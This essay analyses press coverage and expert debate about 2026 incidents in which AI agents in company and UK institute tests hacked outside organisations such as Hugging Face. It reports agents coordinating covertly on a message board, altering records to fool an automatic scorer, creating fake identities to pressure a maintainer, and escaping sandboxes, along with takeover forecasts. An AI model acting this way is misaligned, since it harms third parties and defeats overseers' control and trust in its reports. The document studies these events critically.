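The company explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis, in which it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. This is a sensible account of the error, and it suggests a simple rule for first statements. Six days is long enough to establish that a model entered a company's database, but finding out why took several methods and another six weeks. (How such corrections affect trust in the company is a separate question.)

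### The UK institute, Meta and Google

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in its own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities online and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. AISI had found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

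AISI stressed that no agent had escaped from a sandbox, as it had given its agents internet access on purpose.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, nearly 2,000 times the rate that Anthropic found in July. The rates differ partly because the two organisations counted different sets of runs. AISI counted runs of one hard challenge with the internet switched on, and in some of them a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have had internet access. Most of AISI's 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent events. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", and said that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

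Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Axios covered Meta's admission in half a sentence of its article about OpenAI's August report. CNN gave it its own headline that month, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". The word "also" presents the incident as one of a series. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies and called this the "first known breakout" by Google's AI.

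### Further episodes in September and October

Until the end of August, the public had heard about these incidents mainly from the organisations involved. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then searched for more sites and began to find them within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 12 further websites. One was a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July.

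OpenAI had said on July 28 that its models used "publicly-available services", such as sites for sharing text and code, and that the models had not compromised any of them. What the volunteers found doesn't directly contradict this. But OpenAI didn't name any sites in the July statement, and the owner of a small website would have struggled to recognise their own problem in it.

More disclosures came in late September from OpenAI and outside researchers. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, listed the main ones: OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites. In August OpenAI had written that the July events did not affect its customers' data. If the images came from a different episode, both statements are true, but anyone who took the August assurance to cover more than the July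 events was mistaken.

Mills's main story, based on unnamed sources, was that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Axios's headline called them "security incidents", but the article described them more broadly as cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators "would consider problematic". Some were failed attempts, some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm. Many would not count as incidents in the sense used here.

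The total is also less surprising given how many tests the companies ran. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that a model could solve only by escaping. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources described hundreds of thousands of test runs or more at each company. The article did make this point, but well below a claim that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew. Without a breakdown by severity, readers could not tell whether the tens of thousands included a few dozen serious cases or several thousand.

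OpenAI paused some of its training twice during these months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the first pause on August 18 and linked it to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a second reason for caution, having concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The two matters were easy to confuse, and ITPro noted in a headline about Astra that it was not the model that had breached Hugging Face.

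The second pause covered OpenAI's most capable models. In late September a spokesperson told Mills that training would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had paused training because a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the pause had lasted from September 20 to October 1.

In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents, too, had interfered with government websites during testing. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), suggests that the agents failed, but the summary beneath it uses the words "meddled with", which suggest that they had some effect.

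### Which words came from the newsrooms

The words "rogue", "escape" and "hack" all appeared in coverage of OpenAI's July 21 statement, but the statement contains none of them. Fatimah attributed the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI, although Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had referred only to "a significant security incident". Fortune (2026) attributed to OpenAI the claim that the models "escaped control". By the end of July, "rogue" had become an ordinary adjective, and PBS wrote of OpenAI's "rogue models" in a report about Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* shows that a headline based on the same statement could be short and accurate.

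Some coverage also changed the wording of the British report. AISI used the word "unsanctioned", which Civil Service World kept in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) used "rogue" in the headline and "unsanctioned" in the text. People dispute whether "rogue" fairly describes what the models did, but the word is usually the journalist's, even when the sentence begins with "OpenAI says".

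On August 26, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", in quotation marks. Six days later, Axios wrote in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the attack "was a warning shot", with no quotation marks around the phrase and no attribution, and so presented a company's interpretation of its own accident as fact. Axios also reported that "thousands" of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, whereas Wijk and her colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents.

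Some changes of wording kept the original meaning. Anthropic wrote in July that its models "gained unauthorized access" to three organisations' systems, and most newsrooms wrote that the models "hacked" them, which means the same thing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) added that the models had done so "undetected". This was true of the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted, but nobody outside the third yet knew whether it had noticed.

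Headlines could also be milder or less up to date than the statements behind them. The day after Anthropic announced that most of its training had resumed, International Business Times wrote in the full headline of *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) that the company "is pausing" some training and evaluations. By then, only some high-risk training environments were still on hold. When Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, the CBS News headline was *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. It omitted the more serious fact that the model had gone on to break into other organisations' systems.

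KSL's headline, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, was better because it included both the hacking and the earlier review's failure to find it. But neither headline included the most important change in the assessment, that Anthropic no longer stood by its explanation of the first three incidents. A revised explanation is harder to fit in a headline than a new incident, so people who mainly read headlines may still believe that the models made an understandable mistake.

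### What outside investigators could examine

Nearly everything the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. The main exception is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when gaps in the data were found. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

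OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the signs that staff had seen in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from July 7 or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done worse things, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

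They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They disclosed one such cut, about how the main model had been trained and used, and said that OpenAI had made no undisclosed cuts that were important to their conclusions. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, some of which they accepted.

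There was also so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues did not notice them lying but were not confident that they would have caught a lie. The central findings still deserve a good deal of trust, because the messages and reasoning of the agents under study support them directly. The investigators' impressions of those agents' skill and coordination are less reliable.

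Wijk and colleagues' report filled some of the gaps in OpenAI's. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not reproduce it either, but reported that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one intended way of solving each task. They also reported that in every case they saw, when agents reasoned about altering their records, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer. None mentioned hiding anything from people, which corrects an impression that press accounts of a "cover up" could give.

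METR has asked for more access than it got at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which the company described in September, is closer to what METR asked for. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the parties can extend. In July Anthropic had also talked about letting METR run the relevant models. AISI planned a review by METR too, but the two were still deciding what METR would examine when AISI published its report in August.

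## The view that incidents should be presented as warnings

People who hold this view think that the summer's incidents were alarming and that a soothing account of them must be inaccurate. They can cite strong evidence from Wijk and colleagues, who reported that over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face quickly joined it, although agents realised that it was unethical and outside their task. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* highlighted another of their findings, that in three to six cases an agent briefly considered alerting a human to hacking, cheating or something similar, but none did so.

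A warning in this sense doesn't need a dramatic tone. AISI's August report was sober, but its description of the agent that invented identities to get malicious code accepted could still alarm readers. People who hold this view object to accounts that give the facts and then imply there is little to worry about.

### The argument over "rogue"

Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, gave Live Science an account of that kind in July. He said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". In his view, people had set a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the usual controls and underestimated how the models might get there. Haggstrom accepted almost all the facts in the article but called the "didn't go rogue" framing "deeply misleading". He compared the models to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by following its orders to make as many paperclips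 as possible. That machine never develops its own agenda either, so Haggstrom argued that "it didn't go rogue" is no reason to stop worrying.

This is a good argument about the word. In one respect the facts are worse than the comparison suggests, because the paperclip maximiser breaks no instructions, while OpenAI's agents used methods other than the one they had been told to use. But the comparison is a poor guide to how dangerous today's agents are, because the imaginary machine can defeat anyone who tries to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face faded once many of the agents' runs had ended, and Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky".

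Haggstrom and others also stress that theorists had predicted this kind of failure. The prediction counts in the theorists' favour only as far as a different outcome would have counted against them. The essayist Venkatesh Rao, in a commentary written with AI assistance, accused the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz of making the theory too hard to refute. On Rao's reading, Mowshowitz took even the agents' mistake about how the scorer worked as a sign of sophisticated reasoning. Rao also separated three meanings of "rogue". Haggstrom's argument requires only one of them, that the agents planned their own route to the goal they had, which they clearly did. They also organised themselves to some extent, but nobody has shown that they invented a final goal of their own.

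### What the event added to the forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how the incident changed his mind. He had recently interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, another of the investigators, and had doubted Greenblatt's account of how people might lose control of AI. He found it hard to believe that an AI would build an elaborate conspiracy to pass a test, that copies working on other tasks would join in, or that none of them would give the scheme away. Greenblatt was investigating the incident at the time and already knew of a counterexample to each objection, but could not mention it. People could have argued about these objections for years, but one documented case showed that such things can happen, though not how often they do.

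The event surprised specialists too. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and looked for an answer key. She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other, but thought the report might be garbled. If someone who studies loss of control professionally was so wrong about what had happened, forecasts had probably not prepared anyone else.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander argued that the limited damage, which some people found reassuring, was no good reason to think the danger small. He gave three analogies: a patient with cancer may at first have only a mild cough, the first bomb at Pearl Harbor might have killed nobody, and the edge of a hurricane may bring only light rain. In each case the mild beginning confirms that the danger is real. Haggstrom made the same point about AI agents.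 He wrote that, as far as he knew, they had not yet hacked hospitals, banks or nuclear weapons systems, and asked, "how long do we have until that happens?"

The analogies work because doctors and forecasters have seen many cancers and hurricanes and know how they develop. Nobody has that experience with AI agents, so Alexander relied instead on the steady improvement of AI and on what people already know about the harm hacking does. Cotra more directly compared the July incident with the typical published case of six months earlier. The earlier case involved a single agent that edited its tests or opened a file of answers, while the July incident involved more than a thousand agents in projects that outlasted any one of them. Two data points from what companies chose to publish are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit Alexander's reading better than the reassuring one.

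### When a precaution is worth its cost

The remaining argument is that underreacting may do far more harm than overreacting. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of a loss, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of the precaution. Dividing that cost by the size of the loss gives the probability above which the precaution is worth taking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, a destructive attack by AI agents would cost $10 billion. Isolating test systems better would prevent it for $50 million a year, and recalling agents for a year would prevent it for $5 billion.

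| Probability of an attack in a year | Expected loss | Isolation ($50 million) | Recall ($5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 1% | $100 million | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 60% | $6 billion | Worth it | Worth it |

Isolation is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, and the recall only above 50%. If isolation prevented only half of such attacks, its threshold would double to 1%. Precautions that are small compared with the harm they prevent are therefore worth taking even at quite low probabilities, but we still need to estimate the probability.

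An incident can change that estimate. A reader might have thought before July that the yearly chance of a destructive attack was 1 in 1,000. If she decides that the July events were ten times as likely in a world heading for such an attack as in one that was not, her estimate should rise to about 1%, which is high enough to justify isolation. A reader who began at 1 in 100,000 could take the warning just as seriously and correctly arrive at about 1 in 10,000, which is still too low to justify it.

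The rule becomes much less useful when the loss is enormous. With a loss of $100 trillion, the recall is worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 20,000, but nobody can distinguish that probability from 1 in 200,000 for an event that has never happened. The technology site Techdirt presumably had this weakness in mind when it filed an article by Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, under the heading "Pascal's-AI-wager". Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward was reason enough to believe in God. The label is fair where the case for a precaution rests entirely on a tiny chance of extinction, but it doesn't fit the case for isolating test systems properly, because agents have already broken out of them.

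### Who is raising the alarm, and what they want

The people raising the alarm disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, quoted him in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) but wrote that he did not worry much about extinction. Marcus conceded that companies might be exaggerating the risks but still thought that "there are real risks, and there is no plan".

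Marcus's demands grew quickly. On August 31 he told Brangham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that companies should have to follow evolving best practices and face criminal liability if they failed to and caused harm. By September 9 he wanted a public boycott, and by the end of that month a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. He repeated the call for a recall on October 10 in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), after the New York Times reported on incidents at Anthropic. He wrote that agents should come off the market until companies can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". In support he quoted David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI and said the industry's internal controls were "nowhere near what the world expects for a nuclear power facility".

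The comparison with brakes is only partly right. Carmakers usually recall a car for a known fault that they can repair. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab had a robust solution to these problems, so a "temporary" recall might last for years. Most of the summer's incidents also began in companies' own tests, sometimes with models that no customer could use, and a recall would not by itself stop the testing. Marcus's better point is that some of the models involved, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, were also on sale.

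Axios reported safety researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress. Perez said that he and many colleagues were excited about such efforts because they would provide more time. Interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra thought that the July attack might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

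### Agent "civilizations"

The most widely read warning was Patel's August 29 essay, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. It opened with "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI, and compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The next day Bregman (2026), a Dutch historian, retold the story as one of secret swarms and "societies". A day later, 极客公园's *OpenAI内部，AI建立了三代“文明”* (2026) told Chinese readers about the three generations of "civilization".

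Much of this is accurate. About 1,200 agents used the board, later agents found what earlier ones had left there, and OpenAI itself reported that agents gained full control of a research cluster. Patel was right to complain that nobody independent had examined the cluster incident.

Some of this commentary went further than the evidence. Patel wrote that the agents could have copied their own weights out of OpenAI, although he doubted that they had. An OpenAI researcher replied that the systems the agents took over were separate from those with access to the weights, and Patel added the reply to his essay. Platformer's column quoted the speculation without the reply, in wording that still said the agents had "the necessary access". Bregman wrote that each generation "carried on where the last group stopped", but OpenAI had wiped the first message board on July 4, and by his own account the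 second group rebuilt it from scratch.

Talk of agents that "sacrificed" themselves is harder to judge. Some agents did give up a chance of passing their own task to get information for the others, and said so in their reasoning. But agents recruiting others looked for those with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Wijk and colleagues used the plainer term "self-risking experiments", which covers both cases.

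In her most quoted line, Cotra judged the July attack to be "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. There is no scale for checking that figure. One reader took it to mean that a takeover might come within six months and asked how that could happen. On August 30 Cotra explained that she expected agents to be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company within six months, and she thought it plausible that a takeover could follow from there. This explanation is still frightening, but it gives a forecast that people can start to check in early 2027.

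Marcus shared Patel's alarm but not his language. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), he reprinted a long criticism by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to describing software as excited, desperate or dying. Patel replied to such critics in an addendum. He wrote that he found it natural to call the agents a civilization because they called themselves a "collective", but that readers should be extremely concerned "regardless of what vocabulary you want to use". If so, his argument doesn't need the word "civilization", which suggests loyalties and a culture that nobody has shown the agents to have.

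Marcus's own headlines could also go further than the evidence. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), which was based on the Axios story by Mills, used the word "toll", which normally refers to casualties. Marcus did repeat the story's qualification that most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm, and asked, "How about the others?"

### Credibility, and the companies' own alarm

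One objection to vivid warnings is that people who give them lose credibility when the details turn out to be wrong. A post about AI and biological weapons on a programmer's blog urged people to be circumspect in their claims, "and maximally so when raising the alarm" (Willison, 2026). Some safety researchers share this worry. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned in July that people concerned about misalignment might overclaim about the Hugging Face attack and "look foolish when more evidence comes out". He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the attack could not show that such training fails.

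So far, though, the main corrections to the companies' accounts have mostly gone the other way. Platformer had told its readers in July that the agents wanted the answers to a test, and corrected this in September to a motive that it found stranger and more worrying. Anthropic's revised assessment of its own incidents was also harsher than its first. Someone who gave a strong but accurate warning in July would have lost little credibility by the autumn. The risk lies in particular embellishments, such as the escaped weights, because a critic can refute one of those and then dismiss the rest. (How far false alarms make people stop listening is a question for later evidence.)

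The other objection is that AI companies also present incidents as warnings. OpenAI called its own accident a "warning shot". Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called it a "wakeup call" in *Import AI 471* and described the agents' actions as "very scary". Casey Newton, who argued for a slowdown in Platformer, which he writes, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The public has reason to be suspicious of alarm if it makes a product sound powerful or leads to rules that suit the largest companies.

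The crudest form of this suspicion, that OpenAI staged the attack for publicity, is not credible. Newton pointed out that the company had lost control of its models for days and that law enforcement became involved. Alexander added that OpenAI had paused some training, which costs money, though he promised to "eat crow" if the pause had another cause. These replies show that the event was real, but they don't rule out that OpenAI chose its words with its business in mind. Newton conceded that a company might gain something from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability.

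One way to judge a warning is to consider whether it goes against the interests of the person giving it. Hubinger wrote that his employer, Anthropic, did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Perez thought the right response to the Hugging Face incident was to act as if it had happened to Anthropic. Neither statement helps to sell Claude, although both men support a slowdown that some investors see as an attempt by the leading companies to write the rules in their own favour. Marcus has no AI model to sell, and he wants criminal liability for the companies that are issuing their own warnings.

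## The view that talk of rogue AI misleads and excuses companies

Some people who, like Marcus, want to hold AI companies liable think that talk of rogue agents makes this harder. A newspaper that says an AI "went rogue" presents the machine as the actor and leaves out the people who built it, chose the test and left it running. These critics think the phrase excuses the company and also advertises its product, since only a very capable machine could go rogue.

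Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued in one interview that talk of rogue AI is misleading and excuses companies. The institute quotes her as saying the July attack was a story about "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it. She said it was convenient for OpenAI to present its models as having autonomy or intent, because this absolved the company and made the models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable".

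### The decisions behind the attack

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of the accountability argument in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, using a timeline of the 64 days from May 26, when an OpenAI team first noticed the message board, to July 29. They take most of their facts from OpenAI's own reports but read them as a series of choices. For example, after agents had gained administrator control of the service for installing packages, OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI confirmed on July 20 that its own models were responsible, but took until July 23 to shut down the research models. On July 29 it found one last version still running.

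A regulator can investigate all of this without determining how the models reasoned. It can find out who decided to restart the tests on July 7, what that person knew, and whether a careful company would have done the same. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "AI model hazards" for such conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. The public record already emphasises the models' behaviour, because the main outside investigation, by Wijk and colleagues, studied the agents and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

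The choice of words could also matter in court. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is an offence only if done knowingly. Saying that the AI acted alone therefore helps a company accused of hacking, but it helps much less against a negligence claim, which doesn't require intent to harm.

The test's design also supports the critics. Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published by Cybernetic Forests, points out that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. Some of this gap is expected, because an agent that can solve its task has little reason to ask for help. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have reduced the temptation considerably by removing the impossible tasks. Customers would find this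 harder to do, since they may not know that a task they give an agent is impossible.

Salvaggio also objects to how people count the agents. About 95% of those involved ran on the same internal model, so "1,200 agents" mostly means one model run many times. This weakens any impression that hundreds of independent minds approved the plan. He goes too far in writing that OpenAI didn't even monitor the test, because a monitoring tool raised an alert in June. Staff saw the alert and carried on, which is arguably worse for the company than not monitoring at all.

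Salvaggio calls the result of such storytelling a "system from nowhere", a machine with no makers. Patel's essay about agent civilizations is an example. Patel wrote in the opening paragraph that humans remained "more or less in the dark about the scope of the conspiracy". This is accurate about the scope, but the paragraph doesn't mention that staff had seen warnings and restarted the tests. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* made a similar complaint, that word choices can shift responsibility for the attack from a company to the AI it built. On September 11, an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also blamed human decisions instead of rogue AI. Higgins (2026) cites it with approval in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*.

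### The dispute over disclosure as marketing

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, the legal scholar Klonick (2026) applied the term "criti-hype" to the July disclosure. The term comes from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel and means criticism that accepts a company's largest claims about its technology and so advertises it. Klonick thought that OpenAI had described models so capable that they fought their way out of a sandbox, when it could have described a badly built sandbox. OpenAI had also brought the victim, Hugging Face, into its trusted-access programme, making it a user of the models that had attacked it. "The apology doubles as an advertisement", she wrote, noting that OpenAI was about to sell shares to the public.

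Strictly speaking, "criti-hype" refers to critics adopting a company's picture of its product, not to the company's own hype. One example in Klonick's article is Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI. Miotti compared advanced models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. In _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) extend the worry to protesters, arguing that people who attack "AI" as if it were a single agent reinforce the corporate power they oppose.

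Criti-hype is a limited concept because it applies equally to true and false warnings. At the Black Hat conference, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said that "AI orchestrated, fully automated offensive attacks are real now". He was boasting about the company's technology, and the attack on Hugging Face had just shown that the statement was true. Calling a statement criti-hype may be a good reason to check it, but the label doesn't establish whether it is true.

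The main objection to the marketing theory is that the disclosure hurt OpenAI. Within two days, members of Congress introduced a bill with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Nguyen and colleagues say that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. Jake Williams, a security specialist whom Klonick quotes, suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's laboratory and wondered why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

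The damage to OpenAI is strong evidence against a stunt, but Klonick never alleged one. Her claim is about wording, and the damage is weaker evidence against that. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives OpenAI some credit for speed but notes that Hugging Face had told the police about the attack before OpenAI admitted its part. OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent for long, so it would have suffered much of the damage anyway, but it could still choose how to describe the event. Hutchins called the result "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and Heather Ceylan, the head of security at the software company Box, thought that both companies came out looking suspiciously good.

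Some critics misreport the wording. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the companies were in effect saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame". OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in its July statement, and it admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards. The critics have a better case with "hyperfocused" and "extreme lengths", which direct attention to the models' determination. But they offer no figures on customers or investors to show that such phrases sold anything. Klingebiel thought that years of talk about dangerous, powerful AI had helped to cause the public backlash against the industry.

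Klonick was more concerned about the effect on legislation. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. She saw this as a remedy for an overly powerful machine, when the actual problem was a company that had disabled safeguards and misconfigured its containment. She preferred mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for companies' internal tests, which most AI rules do not cover. A poorly chosen law is also hard to replace, as with the rules that led to cookie notices on websites.

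Her proposals fit the evidence well, but she contrasts them too sharply with the bill, which would also require companies to report safety incidents. A duty to be able to stop models quickly would address an actual failure, because OpenAI needed nine days after confirming its models' involvement to find the last version still running.

### Lawson's list of tactics

The critics also examine the wording of people outside the companies. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Sean Lawson (2026) critiqued an October 22 post by Marcus with a headline about AI agents and American banks. Lawson had earlier studied predictions of doom in the US cybersecurity debate, and he found the same tactics in the post.

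One is conflation, or treating many different threats as one. Marcus's post combined agents that accessed bank accounts, cyberattacks in Japan, a Latin American "Cybercartel" and deepfakes. Lawson objects that the combined threat looks larger than any of its parts and is harder to respond to, since no single measure would deal with all of them.

Strategic ambiguity means wording vague enough that readers fill in the missing details. Words such as "ominously" and "mayhem" suggest severity without specifying any damage. Marcus also wrote that an attack on refrigeration systems in France "may have been facilitated by agents", which leaves readers to infer the cause.

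The French attack also illustrates appropriation, which means using fear from one kind of event to raise fear of another. Hackers had attacked supermarket refrigerators, but experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. The page that Marcus linked to did not mention AI agents. In the extreme form of appropriation, which Lawson calls "turning fact into fiction", a writer attributes an event to AI without evidence. The last tactic he describes is determinism, or presenting a forecast as certain.

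The list is useful for checking a text, but its item on hedging needs care, because honest writing about an unexplained attack has to use words like "may". The problem with Marcus's sentence was that he gave no reason to think agents were involved. Lawson also criticised the Associated Press, which wrote that any role for AI was unclear and then quoted an engineering professor who suggested that a laboratory experiment might have gone wrong. The passage contained no evidence that anything like this had happened in France, though the idea was not absurd, since OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian health department website a month earlier.

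Lawson's list also applies to critics of the term "rogue AI". In a September 13 thread, Miers (2026), a law professor, attributed "most if not all" of the recent incidents to engineers who had misconfigured their own tests. That groups together different cases, since the UK institute, for example, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### One headline, written three ways

On July 22, Scientific American published the news story *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). The headline presents the agent as the one that acted and OpenAI as admitting it. Rewriting the headline with a different actor shows what an editor gains and loses by the change.

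| Headline | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents go rogue and hack Hugging Face | Software carried out the attack without orders | Whose agents they were, and that the company was testing them with reduced safeguards |
| OpenAI breaches Hugging Face in botched hacking test | OpenAI is answerable for the attack, and its test went wrong | That agents chose the target, and that nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack |
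| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face during test with reduced safeguards | Whose agents attacked, and in what conditions the company ran them | That the attack was outside the agents' task, and that staff had seen earlier warnings |

The second version follows a normal convention. Newspapers write that an oil company spilled oil, and readers don't take this to mean that its directors did it on purpose. But hacking is usually deliberate, so some readers would conclude that OpenAI's employees had attacked a competitor. The third version avoids this problem and is no longer than Cameron's headline, but it still needs an opening sentence to explain that the attack was not part of the test.

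Real headlines covered the whole range. The Austrian broadcaster ORF had an AI breaking out and hacking "another company's platform", in the translation given by ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own", which no investigation has supported. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, named both parties and made the company the subject of the verb. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* took a different approach and turned the blame itself into the news. (Experiments have tested whether wording of this kind changes what readers believe or whom they blame.)

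### How much the critics think the incidents reveal

People who reject the word "rogue" disagree about whether anything new happened. At one end, the journalist Higgins wrote in October that the agents had followed a logical path that poor restrictions left open, and had not been "cheating" or "hacking". In his view, they had coordinated as instructed and left messages as programmed. He also argued that either OpenAI had permitted access to Hugging Face or its guardrails were inadequate.

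The guardrails were clearly inadequate, but that doesn't mean the agents weren't hacking. Higgins is also wrong about the instructions. OpenAI had trained a model to collaborate with other agents, but it intended to keep the agents in this test isolated from one another, and they found their own way to communicate. He advised readers to be skeptical of the outside investigators' conclusions because OpenAI had restricted what they could examine, but those limits give little reason to doubt what the agents did.

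Moody, writing in Techdirt, called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is "great for clickbait headlines", but he also described behaviour that he found worrying. On the German wiki, agents had created an account that imitated an administrator's name by replacing one letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one. In the British test, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code. Moody's headline combined a denial that agents were going rogue with researchers' calls for a slowdown.

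Miers also thinks the danger has grown, for a reason unrelated to the agents' motives. Companies leave minor security flaws unfixed because human hackers rarely have time to exploit them. AI can find such flaws and chain them together faster than any person, so a flaw that companies could reasonably ignore a few years ago may now need urgent repair. Because "ordinary bad engineering" is widespread, blaming an incident on it is less reassuring than it sounds.

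### Behaviour that nobody directed

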